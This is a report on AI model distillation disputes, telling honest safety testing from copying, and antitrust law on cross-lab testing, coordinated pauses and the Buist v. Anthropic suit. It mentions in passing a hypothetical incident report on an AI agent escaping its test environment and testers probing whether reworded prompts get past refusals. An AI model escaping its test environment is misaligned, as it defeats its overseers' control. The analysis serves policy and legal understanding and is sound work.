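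The evidence of purpose is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. The campaign's timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A safety tester would also want to examine a new model, but it would have less reason to divert half its traffic from an unfinished test.

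On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming the four Chinese companies in the table and two more, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that the companies had used billions of tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) across millions of exchanges since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies described the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of alleging that Beijing directed them.

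All these accounts come from the accusers. The American developers compete with the companies they name, and Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and the agencies describe similar methods of hiding traffic, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms.

The numbers also measure how much the companies asked for, not how much their models improved. The agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that it was unlikely to be the main reason those companies kept up with American rivals, and two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

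### Whether distillation is standard practice

At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called distillation "a neutral technical means" that American companies also use, according to CTILS's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*. The ministry's position has not been entirely consistent. Its July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, denied that Chinese companies distilled American models at all, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

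At least one American developer, xAI, has admitted to distilling a rival's models. When Musk testified on 30 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, its lawyer asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own. Musk said that AI companies generally did this and, when pressed, answered "Partly". Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) calls the practice common but "less and less accepted". xAI's own terms forbade customers to use Grok in this way.

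The lawyer then asked whether OpenAI's technology had helped to develop xAI in any way. Musk replied that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. Validating a model means checking it, so Musk answered a question about development by describing a kind of test. A developer that compares its model with a rival's and then trains on the differences is both testing its model and developing it.

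Other American companies have defended distillation in general terms. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter that Microsoft organised in July and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique for "model improvement, evaluation, and validation" and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

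Distillation is not illegal in itself. Anthropic's report calls it legitimate and says that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Toner adds that academics commonly distil commercial models for research, and that most people accept this as long as the researchers aren't building a competitor. The dispute is over lying to get access and training a competing model without permission, which breaches the competitor-use bans. Toner also suggests that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

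### Signs in the rival's logs

A developer that suspects a tester of copying can examine its own records to see what the prompts were about, how many there were, how repetitive they were and who sent them.

The subject of the prompts doesn't reliably show whether a rival is testing safety or copying capabilities. Prompts about pathogens suggest a safety test and prompts about programming suggest copying, but hacking tests also involve programming, and copying can involve sensitive subjects. DeepSeek's alleged prompts to Claude included questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, which might have looked like a test for political bias. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted Claude's rewritten versions of these questions to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

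Requests for a model's reasoning are just as ambiguous. Google and Anthropic treat attempts to extract that reasoning as a sign of copying, but safety testers also want to read it.

High volume is suspicious, but an account that sends few prompts may still belong to a large campaign. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days average 640,000 a day. Spread evenly across 25,000 accounts, that is about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might have. An honest tester that sends 10,000 prompts in an afternoon from a single account would stand out much more. Anthropic therefore looks for coordination between accounts, such as shared payment methods and identical timing.

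The way prompts repeat helps distinguish a safety test from copying more than the amount of repetition does. A tester that wants to know how often a model misbehaves will send exactly the same prompt many times. Someone collecting training data usually wants variety, so they send thousands of different tasks in the same format. But safety testers also reword prompts to see whether small changes get past a refusal, and someone collecting training data may request ten answers to one question and keep the best.

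Using a rival's model to grade answers is harder to explain as a test of that model. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had given Claude marking instructions and answers to grade, using it as the grader in DeepSeek's training. In an ordinary safety test, the tester grades the rival's answers. If the tester instead sends its own model's answers to the rival's model for marking, it is collecting grades it could train on. It might still only be measuring its own model's safety, but then it is using the rival's product as a tool and should say so.

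Hidden identity is probably the best evidence of copying in the disclosed campaigns, since a company that uses thousands of false accounts expects the developer to object. But some honest testers may hide their identity because they worry that a rival will give a known tester's account a better-behaved model, although deception brings the legal risks described earlier. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese researcher who wanted to test Claude's safety might use the same resellers as a distiller.

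An account's stated purpose also proves little about its actual use. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because, it says, people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. If so, security research has already served as cover for copying.

A developer can also spoil a safety test by mistaking the tester for a distiller. The Next Web reports that the three agencies advised developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. Google already has defences that can make its outputs less useful for training. A safety tester flagged by mistake could measure the altered answers and publish false results about the model that other customers use. Toner warns that many measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate activity.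 An honest tester therefore has a practical reason to identify itself, in addition to the legal ones.

### Signs in the tester's records

Better evidence of purpose is usually in the tester's hands: what it stored, who received it and what it published.

A company that keeps every answer might be preparing to train on them, but a careful tester also keeps transcripts so that others can check the scoring. Deleting the answers does not prove that the company never trained on them, because it could train a model first, keep the benefit, and then truthfully say that it holds none of the rival's data. It helps to know where the answers were stored before they were deleted, because a copy in a folder that only the testing team can open is much less worrying than one in the storage that feeds the company's training runs.

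The names of the people who received the results are also useful, but their jobs matter less than whether they were given full answers or only findings. An AI developer's safety team often helps to train the company's models, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of training. Distillation could therefore occur even if only safety staff saw the rival model's answers. A product manager who sees a single percentage learns something about a competitor but has nothing to train a model on.

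Publication gives outsiders something to check, and it would be odd for a tester to collect thousands of answers about a danger and never warn anyone. But publication doesn't rule out copying. A company can publish a safety report and train on the same answers, and the Shanghai researchers published a paper about their distillation. A tester may also have good reasons not to publish, for instance if the report would teach readers how to get dangerous instructions from the model. A private report to the rival would then be better evidence of a safety purpose than silence.

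### Firm A's 10,000 prompts

The size of a test reveals little. Suppose Firm A sends Firm B's model 10,000 prompts from an account in Firm A's name, of which 9,000 invite dangerous behaviour and 1,000 are coding tasks. The answers to the dangerous prompts average 400 tokens, because many are short refusals, and the coding answers average 2,000.

- Dangerous behaviour: 9,000 × 400 = 3.6 million tokens
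- Coding: 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 million tokens
- Total: 5.6 million tokens

Coding makes up 10% of the prompts but about 36% of the output, so a summary that counts only prompts would understate how much code Firm A received.

The whole test is much smaller than most of the disclosed campaigns. It involved 10,000 exchanges, while DeepSeek's campaign allegedly involved 15 times as many and Alibaba's more than 2,000 times as many. The American agencies accused Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and even two billion would be about 360 times what Firm A collected.

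These numbers are not enough to clear Firm A. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers, and Firm A has twice as many. Even 1,000 well-chosen solutions might help it improve one narrow coding skill. The other 9,000 prompts would be a cheap way to hide that purpose. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, the answers to them would cost Firm A $90, plus a little for the prompts themselves.

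It would be just as wrong to condemn Firm A for sending more prompts. If it ran every prompt ten times only to measure more reliably how often the model misbehaves, it would collect 100,000 answers and 56 million tokens. The campaign that Google classified as an attack involved about as many exchanges.

Now suppose that the 1,000 coding tasks ask for login pages, payment forms and other software that criminals often attack. Firm A might run them to learn whether Firm B's model writes code with security holes, or to collect examples for training its own coding model. Firm B's logs would be identical in both cases. Even if Firm A ran the test honestly, an engineer there could find the answers six months later and add them to a training set, and that training would still breach a typical competitor-use ban.

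Firm B could learn more by asking how Firm A will grade the code. A test for security holes needs a grader that looks for them. If Firm A plans only to check whether the programs work, it is usually measuring the quality of the product, though a test of a model's hacking ability also needs to check whether its programs work. Firm A should be able to explain in advance what danger the coding tasks measure and what result would worry it.

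### Learning from a rival's refusals

In the hardest cases, Firm A has both a real safety purpose and a commercial one. Suppose Firm B's model refuses 400 dangerous prompts that Firm A's model answers. Firm A would be irresponsible to ignore this, and fixing its model would also make it easier to sell to cautious customers. Firm A's possible responses differ in how much they use Firm B's model.

| Firm A's response | Role of Firm B's model in the training |
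|---|---|
| Staff read the refusals and rewrite Firm A's own rules on what to refuse | None, although staff learned from its answers |
| Staff write new refusals to the 400 prompts and train on those | It showed Firm A which prompts to choose |
| Firm A trains its model to reproduce Firm B's refusals | It wrote the training data |
| Firm B's model scores Firm A's new refusals, and Firm A trains on the scores | It graded the training |

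If Firm A reads Firm B's refusals and rewrites its own rules, it is learning from a competitor in the ordinary way, much as a carmaker might study a rival's seat belts. Training a model to reproduce those refusals is distillation, and so is training it on Firm B's scores. Both probably breach a ban on using outputs to develop a competing model, even if the motive is good. Writing new refusals to the same prompts is the hardest case to classify, because Firm A would train on its own words but would have used Firm B's answers to decide which prompts to refuse. OpenAI may have done something similar before it lost access to Claude.

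The usual safety argument against distillation is weak here. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum object that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, but Firm A is copying the safeguards, and the public is better off if both models refuse to help with a pathogen. The commercial objection remains, because Firm B paid to work out what its model should refuse and may invest less in that work if competitors can copy the results for free. Copying refusals also copies mistakes. If Firm B's model wrongly turns away a chemistry student, Firm A's model may learn to do the same, and both models will lack safeguards against any danger that Firm B overlooked.

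Firm A could also learn from those mistakes. If it finds that Firm B's model refuses harmless chemistry questions, it can train its own model to answer them, which would please customers without making the model more dangerous. This use of a safety test is purely commercial, but it is also the kind of competition that benefits customers, unless Firm A had promised to use the results only for safety.

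Asking whether Firm A's real purpose was safety or profit will therefore often be inconclusive. It is easier to establish whether Firm B's answers or scores entered Firm A's training, and whether Firm A had told Firm B that they would. Firm A's response is also informative when Firm B's model answers dangerous prompts that Firm A's model refuses. Firm A could keep quiet and enjoy the advantage. Telling Firm B privately would help a competitor fix its product, which a company interested only in copying has little reason to do.

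## When testing between rivals breaks competition law

If Firm A tells Firm B which dangerous prompts its model answered, two competitors are sharing non-public information about one of their products. American competition law usually allows this. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that courts would uphold most joint safety work if anyone challenged it. Tests carry the most legal risk when they reveal a company's plans or end in a promise to hold back a product. If someone challenges such a test, an American court decides whether the companies made an agreement and how strictly to judge it. Unless the court condemns the agreement outright, it then examines what information they shared and whether competition suffered.

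### Whether the companies made an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only a "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A developer that tests a rival's public model on its own initiative has agreed to nothing except the rival's terms of service. It can break those terms, or use the results to beat the rival, without violating section 1. The tester could argue that the competitor-use ban in those terms is itself an illegal restraint. But it would probably have to prove that the ban harms the whole market, which is difficult while customers can choose among several developers.

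Companies that arrange to test each other's models have an agreement, but a promise to run prompts doesn't restrain competition. The dispute will be over whether they also agreed on something else, such as launch dates. Few companies would write that down, so courts infer it from what the companies did. Under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), plaintiffs can't rely only on competitors having behaved alike. If four developers all delay their models after reading the same frightening test result, for example, each may have decided independently.

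However, companies can form an agreement without negotiating. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and demanding limits on how cheaply other cinemas showed their films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy, even without direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other. A test coordinator who emailed every developer to propose that nobody launch until all had passed would create similar evidence.

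Even an offer that nobody accepts can be risky. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a separate ban on unfair methods of competition, which doesn't require a completed agreement. In 2006 it used this power against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after an executive told analysts on a conference call how the company would end a price war with its main rival. AI developers also make conditional promises in public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". This was part of a public policy debate and set no commercial terms, so it is very different from the Valassis case. A company would still be safer saying that it will pause if its own model fails a test than saying that it will pause if its rivals do.

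### Which standard applies

Courts apply the per se rule to agreements between competitors that fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, and the companies can't defend themselves by showing that they had good reasons. For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, and the companies can respond that it also helped competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way. Courts occasionally take a "quick look" when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that an agreement would hurt customers.

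A restriction can escape the per se rule if it is a reasonable part of a useful joint project. In Polk Bros. v. Forest City (1985), two retailers built a shared store and agreed not to sell each other's products there. The appeals court applied the rule of reason because their agreement had helped make the store possible. Similarly, a tester's promise to give a rival 30 days to fix a dangerous flaw before the tester publishes it helps make a safety test possible.

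Companies couldn't justify every promise by attaching it to a safety test. Felstead gives the example of two leading developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford more safety research. In another example, two developers agree that one will take business customers and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Courts would probably condemn both agreements per se, however sincere the companies were.

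The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing. Felstead believes the Act would probably cover two developers that design and run adversarial tests together. It does not protect agreements to restrict the marketing of a product, or exchanges of commercial data that aren't needed for the research.

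### What information passes

Competitors can break section 1 just by exchanging information. In United States v. Container Corp. (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed what to charge, but they supplied about 90% of the boxes in the south-eastern United States and their products were nearly identical. The Supreme Court found that the exchange had kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise might have.

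The Court took a more careful approach in United States v. United States Gypsum (1978). Plasterboard makers had phoned each other to check the prices they were offering to specific customers. The Court held that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, because they can make a market work better, and told judges to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The companies also argued that they needed the calls to comply with another federal law, which allowed a special discount if it matched a rival's offer. The Court refused to exempt the calls for that reason. A legal duty to test its models may therefore not excuse everything a developer tells a rival during testing.

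Todd v. Exxon (2001) is the most useful precedent for someone planning a test. An employee alleged that exchanging detailed salary data had helped 14 oil companies hold down pay. A federal appeals court let the case proceed even though the employee hadn't alleged that the companies agreed on salaries, because the exchange could itself be the illegal agreement. The judges considered how recent and specific the data were, whether the public could see them, and whether the companies met to discuss them. The companies had also matched their jobs against each other's to compare pay. A shared safety benchmark similarly makes different AI models easier to compare, so developers can't rely entirely on the argument that their products are too different for collusion.

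| What courts consider | Test of a public model | Test of an unreleased model | Shared incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether others can get the information | Yes, if they pay for access | No | Usually not before publication |
| Whether it concerns the past or the future | A product already on sale | A future product | A past event, but sometimes also future plans |
| How specific it is | Detailed, but about something competitors can study anyway | Detailed, about one company's next launch | Depends on whether it names models, customers and dates |

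When developers test each other's public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, the models' answers carry little antitrust risk, but the conversations around the test are riskier. Suppose Firm A reports a flaw and an engineer at Firm B replies that the company will fix it in the model it is launching in June. Firm A needed to know that Firm B would fix the flaw, but not when Firm B would launch its next model.

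An unreleased model is harder to share safely. Felstead points out that a competitor could infer market-sensitive information from the model itself, even if nobody mentioned the company's plans. If every leading developer joined Musk's proposed exchange of early access, each would know about the others' launches in advance. The companies could reduce the risk by testing at irregular times, well before anyone had chosen a launch date, or by giving the model to an independent tester instead of a rival.

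An incident report can be useful to competitors without revealing commercial information. For example, a developer might explain how an AI agent escaped from its test environment, which warning signs staff missed and how others could detect the same behaviour. The report should leave out the customer's name, the cost of the repair and any effect on the developer's release schedule. Staff should take the same care at regular meetings about incidents, where they could easily mention such details.

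### What harm follows

Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff must show that the exchange harmed competition. Suppose Firm A plans to launch a better model in March. While arranging a test, it learns that Firm B's next model won't be ready until June, so it delays its launch until May to save money on computing. Neither firm has promised anything about dates. If the improvement was worth $5 a month to each of 10 million subscribers, the two-month delay cost them $100 million. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so the firms could owe $300 million, and a court could make either of them pay all of it.

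Firm A might reply that it would have waited until May anyway. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the June date influenced its decision, perhaps with emails or an older launch plan. The companies could also show that the test found a serious flaw, which made Firm B's model safer and better. That would benefit competition, but it wouldn't justify sharing the date, because Firm A could have found the flaw without knowing when Firm B planned to launch.

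Approval from one government agency wouldn't remove the risk. The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also prosecute antitrust crimes. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal agencies see nothing wrong.

### Safety as a defence

A company might accept that an agreement reduced competition but argue that it was necessary for safety. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had decided that competition was good for the public. It added that exceptions for dangerous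 goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that advanced AI is different in kind. Its worst risks are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought or sold an AI product. A customer who wants a careful engineer can hire one, but a person who dies in a pandemic that somebody started with a model's help had no say in which model they used. Judges might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

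The weakness of this argument is that a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer, and the Court knew that when it ruled. An AI catastrophe could be far larger, but judges would have to decide how likely it was and whether the agreement would prevent it, partly on evidence from companies that would profit from a slower race. The Court has since repeated, in NCAA v. Alston (2021), that people who want an exemption to serve another social goal should ask Congress.

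Lower courts have occasionally been more flexible. In United States v. Brown University (1993), the Justice Department challenged an agreement among leading universities not to compete for students through financial aid. The appeals court told the trial judge to consider the universities' argument that the agreement left more money for poorer applicants. AI developers could cite the case, although the universities were non-profits and also argued that their agreement gave students more choice.

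Safety can still matter in a rule-of-reason case. A test that helps a developer fix its product, or helps customers choose between products, improves competition. The engineers lost because they argued that competition itself was dangerous. Two developers that test each other's models don't need to make that argument unless they also agree to stop competing.

### When a failed test stops other companies' work

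Coordinated pausing, a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that Felstead analyses at length, would turn test results directly into limits on what competitors may build. A tester first checks an advanced model for dangerous capabilities. If the model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. The developer or the tester then notifies other developers, who also pause work on similar models and withhold related research. Everyone investigates the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

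A developer that stops work on its own failed model is acting alone, and a warning to competitors is much like an incident report. The main legal problem arises when competitors have promised to stop too, because one company's failure then reduces what the others produce. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which the table lists from least to most legally risky in Felstead's assessment.

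| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law or regulation that orders them to pause | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little, because each decides for itself |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, each promising to pause if any developer's model fails | Significant, but independent and objective tests would support an argument for the rule of reason |
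| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to commission tests, share failures and pause | Considerable, because a court might condemn it per se |

Separate contracts with an auditor may provide less protection than they seem to. If each developer signs because it knows the others will, a court could find a single agreement among all of them, as in the case of the cinema letter. The auditor would also need firm rules for scoring, because in the earlier example of 200 prompts, a tester could truthfully report a rate of 3% or 20%. If the threshold for a pause were 10%, the choice between those figures would decide whether several companies stopped work, so a competitor should not make that choice.

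Developers are unlikely to pause unless they can check that others have paused too, so an effective pause agreement needs notices, inspections and penalties for cheating. Those clauses would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire". A vague promise would be harder to attack in court, but developers could break it more easily.

OpenAI's charter illustrates the difference between acting alone and acting together. The company says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would presumably need the other company's consent to assist the project, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement could be an illegal agreement to restrict output.

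### Buist v. Anthropic

The lawsuit that four consumers filed on 18 September 2026, Buist v. Anthropic, accuses the leading developers of agreeing to slow down, not of misusing safety tests. The alleged harm, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, is that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their models more slowly. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Stan reports that they want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

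They allege that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It relies on this sequence of statements:

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Use in the plaintiffs' case |
|---|---|---|
| July | Senior staff at several developers acknowledge "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | Early coordination |
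| 12 September | Amodei proposes an industry-wide slowdown and says the government would need to permit some safety talks | The offer |
| 12 September | Musk, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis respond favourably | The acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI will not wait for an antitrust exemption | Knowledge of the legal risk |
| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, says it has worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirmation |

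The main weakness is that these statements don't establish what the companies agreed to do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that the plaintiffs treat as the offer, said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. It committed only Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators. It presented coordination between companies as a later step, parts of which were "legally challenging" and would need government support. This reads more like a proposal for a future agreement than an offer that a competitor could accept immediately.

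The replies were not much more specific. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", but the only firm promise was to give evaluators the same kind of access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither named a model to delay or a limit on its abilities. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described Anthropic's further steps as voluntary, which supports the company's likely defence that it was acting alone.

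The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement hurt them or threatens to. They sued six days after the essay appeared, too soon for subscribers to notice much difference. To calculate damages, they would need to estimate how good the models would have become without an agreement and what that improvement was worth. A court order would be easier to justify, since they would need to show only a threat of harm.

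The plaintiffs' case still has some force. The July statement suggests that no developer wanted to slow down alone, and courts treat conduct as evidence of an agreement when it makes sense only if competitors join in. Lehane's remark also gives the plaintiffs a reason to ask what the companies discussed during those weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports Lehane's reply that existing law lets competitors share safety information, as airlines do. That would be a good defence of sharing information about dangers, but a weak one if the companies had also agreed to release models more slowly.

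No judge had ruled on the complaint when Stan wrote about it on 20 September, and the four companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment. The companies will probably first file a motion to dismiss, which would require a judge to decide whether the allegations, if true, would amount to an illegal agreement. A victory for the plaintiffs would not make safety tests illegal, but if the case gets far enough that each side must hand over documents, messages between testing teams could become evidence.

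### European rules on agreements

The European Union's rules extend further into informal contacts. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", which are contacts through which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even if they never reach an agreement. In T-Mobile Netherlands (2009), the EU's highest court held that a single meeting can be enough. If competitors exchange sensitive information and stay in the market, courts presume they used it. American developers can break these rules if their conduct affects competition in the EU, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover.

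The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how it applies Article 101 to competitors that work together. They treat some exchanges of information as so harmful by nature that the Commission doesn't need to prove any effect on the market. These include exchanges about future prices, commercial strategy and future product features that matter to customers. Early access to a rival's unreleased model could therefore be riskier in Europe than in the United States, where a court would probably apply the rule of reason.

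A company also risks breaking competition law when it receives information it never asked for. If an engineer at Firm B emails Firm B's launch schedule to Firm A during a test, European authorities may presume that Firm A took it into account. Firm A should reply that it does not want such information, keep a record of the reply and stop the email from reaching anyone who plans products.

A coordinated pause would be hard to defend under Article 101, which prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The companies could seek protection under Article 101(3), but the agreement would have to improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave some competition in the market.

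Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Constantin notes that the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards. A separate regulation automatically exempts some joint research, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The largest AI developers might exceed that limit, and the exemption doesn't cover agreements to restrict output.

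European law may leave slightly more room than American law for an argument based on public safety. The sustainability rules allow companies to count benefits to society if the people who benefit largely overlap with the customers harmed by the agreement. Preventing an AI catastrophe would benefit nearly all of a model's users, so developers could argue for the same treatment. In Wouters (2002), the EU's highest court upheld a Dutch bar association's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants because it protected the proper practice of law. But the court ruled in 2023 that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, which might well include a pause.

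### Refusing a rival access

A developer that decides on its own not to let a rival test its model can face a different claim. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, and it doesn't require an agreement. American courts rarely use it to make a company deal with a competitor.

The best-known exception is Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands (1985). Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen and for years had sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It then stopped, and refused to sell the smaller company its lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Aspen Skiing, which had apparently given up sales to weaken a rival.

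In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), a case about a telephone company that gave competitors poor access to its network, the Court limited its Aspen Skiing ruling. It rejected the claim against Verizon and placed Aspen Skiing "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2 liability. The Aspen Skiing Company had refused to sell a rival something it sold to the public, whereas Verizon had never voluntarily sold this kind of access.

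A developer that won't share an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, is therefore in much the same position as Verizon. Closing a competitor's paid API account is closer to Aspen Skiing, especially if the two companies had tested each other's models before. Even then, the competitor would have to prove that the developer had monopoly power, or was dangerously close to getting it, and that the refusal damaged competition. OpenAI could still sell ChatGPT after losing access to Claude. The developer might also have a legitimate reason for refusing, such as evidence of distillation. In 2021 a federal judge held that Facebook's general policy of refusing API access to competing apps did not by itself break section 2.

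The equivalent European rule is Article 102, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Regulators normally presume a company is dominant if it has at least half the market. In Bronner (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger one's home-delivery network. The EU's highest court held that the larger paper had to share its network only if access was indispensable and refusal would eliminate all competition from the smaller one.

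The same court relaxed this test in 2025, after Google refused to make a car-charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The judges held that access to a platform does not have to be indispensable if the dominant company built the platform for others to use. An AI developer's API might count as such a platform. But the maker of the charging app wanted to reach drivers, while a safety tester only wants to examine the model. The tester would still have to explain how losing access weakened competition.

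Several developers that agreed to refuse the same small rival would be in a weaker legal position, because Section 1 and Article 101 would both apply and the rival wouldn't have to prove that any of them had a monopoly or a dominant position.

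## Earlier industries where safety tests and standards were used against competitors

Makers of gas burners, boiler parts and electrical conduit depended on private safety tests long before AI developers did. In each of these industries, a company sued because it believed competitors had used the test to keep its product off the market. Pitofsky, then chairman of the FTC, argued in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that an industry can often regulate itself faster and more flexibly than government can, but that competitors may use the process against new rivals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, quotes one who sees a long history of "industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

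### Withholding a safety seal

Radiant Burners, an Illinois company, made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. In the 1950s the American Gas Association, whose members included utilities, pipeline companies and appliance makers, tested burners in its own laboratories and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its product twice but never got the seal.

Radiant Burners' *Second Amended Complaint* (1958) alleges that the tests followed no consistent, objective standard, and that the local utilities and some of the company's competitors sat on the committee that decided which burners to approve. The complaint says the utilities, each of which had a monopoly in its area, refused to supply gas to unapproved burners. The association and the utilities also allegedly withdrew authorisation from dealers who sold such burners and spread reports that unapproved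 products were unsafe.

Radiant Burners claimed that its burner was safer than the approved metal ones, which could clog and let gas build up until it exploded. It said that it and its predecessors had installed more than 3,000 burners since 1937 without an explosion. No court had examined that claim, because a trial judge dismissed the complaint. According to *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas, Light & Coke Co*, an appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 1959, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 1961. The Supreme Court held that if the utilities had conspired with the manufacturers to refuse gas, their refusal was a boycott that the law forbids outright, even if it hurt only one small company.

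The Court therefore ruled on allegations that Radiant Burners had not yet proved. It was mainly concerned with the refusal to supply gas, without which nobody could use the burner. Something similar could happen in AI if leading developers certified models and the big cloud companies agreed to sell only certified ones. Google is both a developer and a cloud company. A small developer could still sell access through its own API, so it would be better off than a burner maker whose customers had no gas.

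### Writing both the question and the answer

A boiler can explode if it keeps heating when its water runs low, so boilers have a device that cuts off the fuel. For decades McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for these devices. Its version used a float that sank with the water. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a version with a fixed probe. Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, because bubbling water can dip below a probe for a moment while the boiler is still safe.

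The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how M&M used a boiler safety code against Hydrolevel, a competitor that had won an important customer from it in early 1971. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit organisation, wrote the code, which 46 states had adopted. John James, a vice-president of M&M, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. James and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and decided to ask ASME whether the code allowed a time delay. James and Hardin helped to draft the question so that the answer would be no.

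M&M mailed the question to ASME, where an employee followed the normal routine and sent it to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who had helped write it. Hardin treated his answer as "unofficial" to avoid having to show it to the rest of the subcommittee, but it still went out on ASME stationery with the employee's signature. The answer warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during a delay. An appeals court later pointed out that this reasoning was flawed because a device mounted high enough would cut the fuel in time even with a delay.

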